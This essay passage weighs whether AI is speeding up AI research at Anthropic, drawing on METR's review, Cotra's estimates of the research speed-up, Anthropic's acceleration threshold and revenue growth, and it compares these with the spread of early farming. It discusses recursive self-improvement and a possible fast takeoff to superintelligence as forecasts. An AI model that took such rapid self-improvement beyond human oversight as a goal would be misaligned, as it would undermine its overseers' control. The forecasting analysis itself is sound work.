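Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers go faster. The public figures are therefore only part of METR's case, which depends heavily on the internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace.

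A doubled pace of progress implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If software used to supply half of all progress and compute growth hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
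2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time. If the two matter equally, speeding up software by a given factor takes the square of that factor in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3, which means 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for now is 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which agrees with the tenfold estimate. That estimate is harder to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' figure that AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% had become instantaneous and the rest had taken as long as before, Amdahl's law would allow an overall speed-up of only 1.35. Either AI also greatly speeds up the work that people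 still direct, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, defined as two years of progress at the earlier pace in a single year, plausibly because of AI. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that conclusion.

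Anthropic relies on expectations because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score shows how fast research was going when people built the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring is also getting harder as models improve.

We can't tell from one year at a higher rate whether the rate has risen once or will keep rising. The population figures for early farming have the same weakness, since they give a low rate before 5000 BCE and a higher one after it. Cotra argues that the higher rate itself requires AI to speed up researchers more and more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Ben Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next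 year. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI improves itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

### Capability, adoption and output

In early farming, the share of non-shattering ears, the number of farming villages and the size of the population rose on different schedules. AI has three similar growth curves.

| | Early farming | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Non-shattering ears took 2,000 years or more to become the norm | Benchmark scores at Anthropic rising about twice as fast as before October 2025 |
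| Adoption | About 6,000 years from mobile foragers to settled farmers in southwest Asia | Revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 |
| Output | Growth sped up before domestication in some regions, centuries after it in others | World output grew 3.4% in 2025 |

AI capability and adoption are both growing fast, but world output has hardly responded. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that output will follow slowly, but it also fits Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden takeoff and Hanson's model of a new sector that is still small. The present gap therefore can't settle the dispute.

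Revenue is the better curve to watch because it falls between the other two. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. All three figures exceed the threefold growth at which the simple model gives a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. But the model gives that result only if growth continues until AI output rivals the rest of the economy, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth.

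In Hanson's fit, farming grew from 2.5% of the size of the hunting economy in 9700 BCE to parity with it in 4856 BCE, which took 5.3 doublings of 909 years each. A sector growing eightfold a year would double that many times in about 21 months. Starting from 0.1% of world output, it would reach parity with the rest of the economy in a little over three years if nothing slowed it. Something almost certainly would, since no company can install chips, build power stations or win customers at that rate for long.

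Those limits belong to the twenty-first century. We can't estimate how fast people can build a power station from how long wheat took to evolve ears that hold their grain, or predict whether companies will keep buying AI from Ohalo's abandoned fields, if they were fields. The relevant evidence comes from electricity, computers and AI itself.
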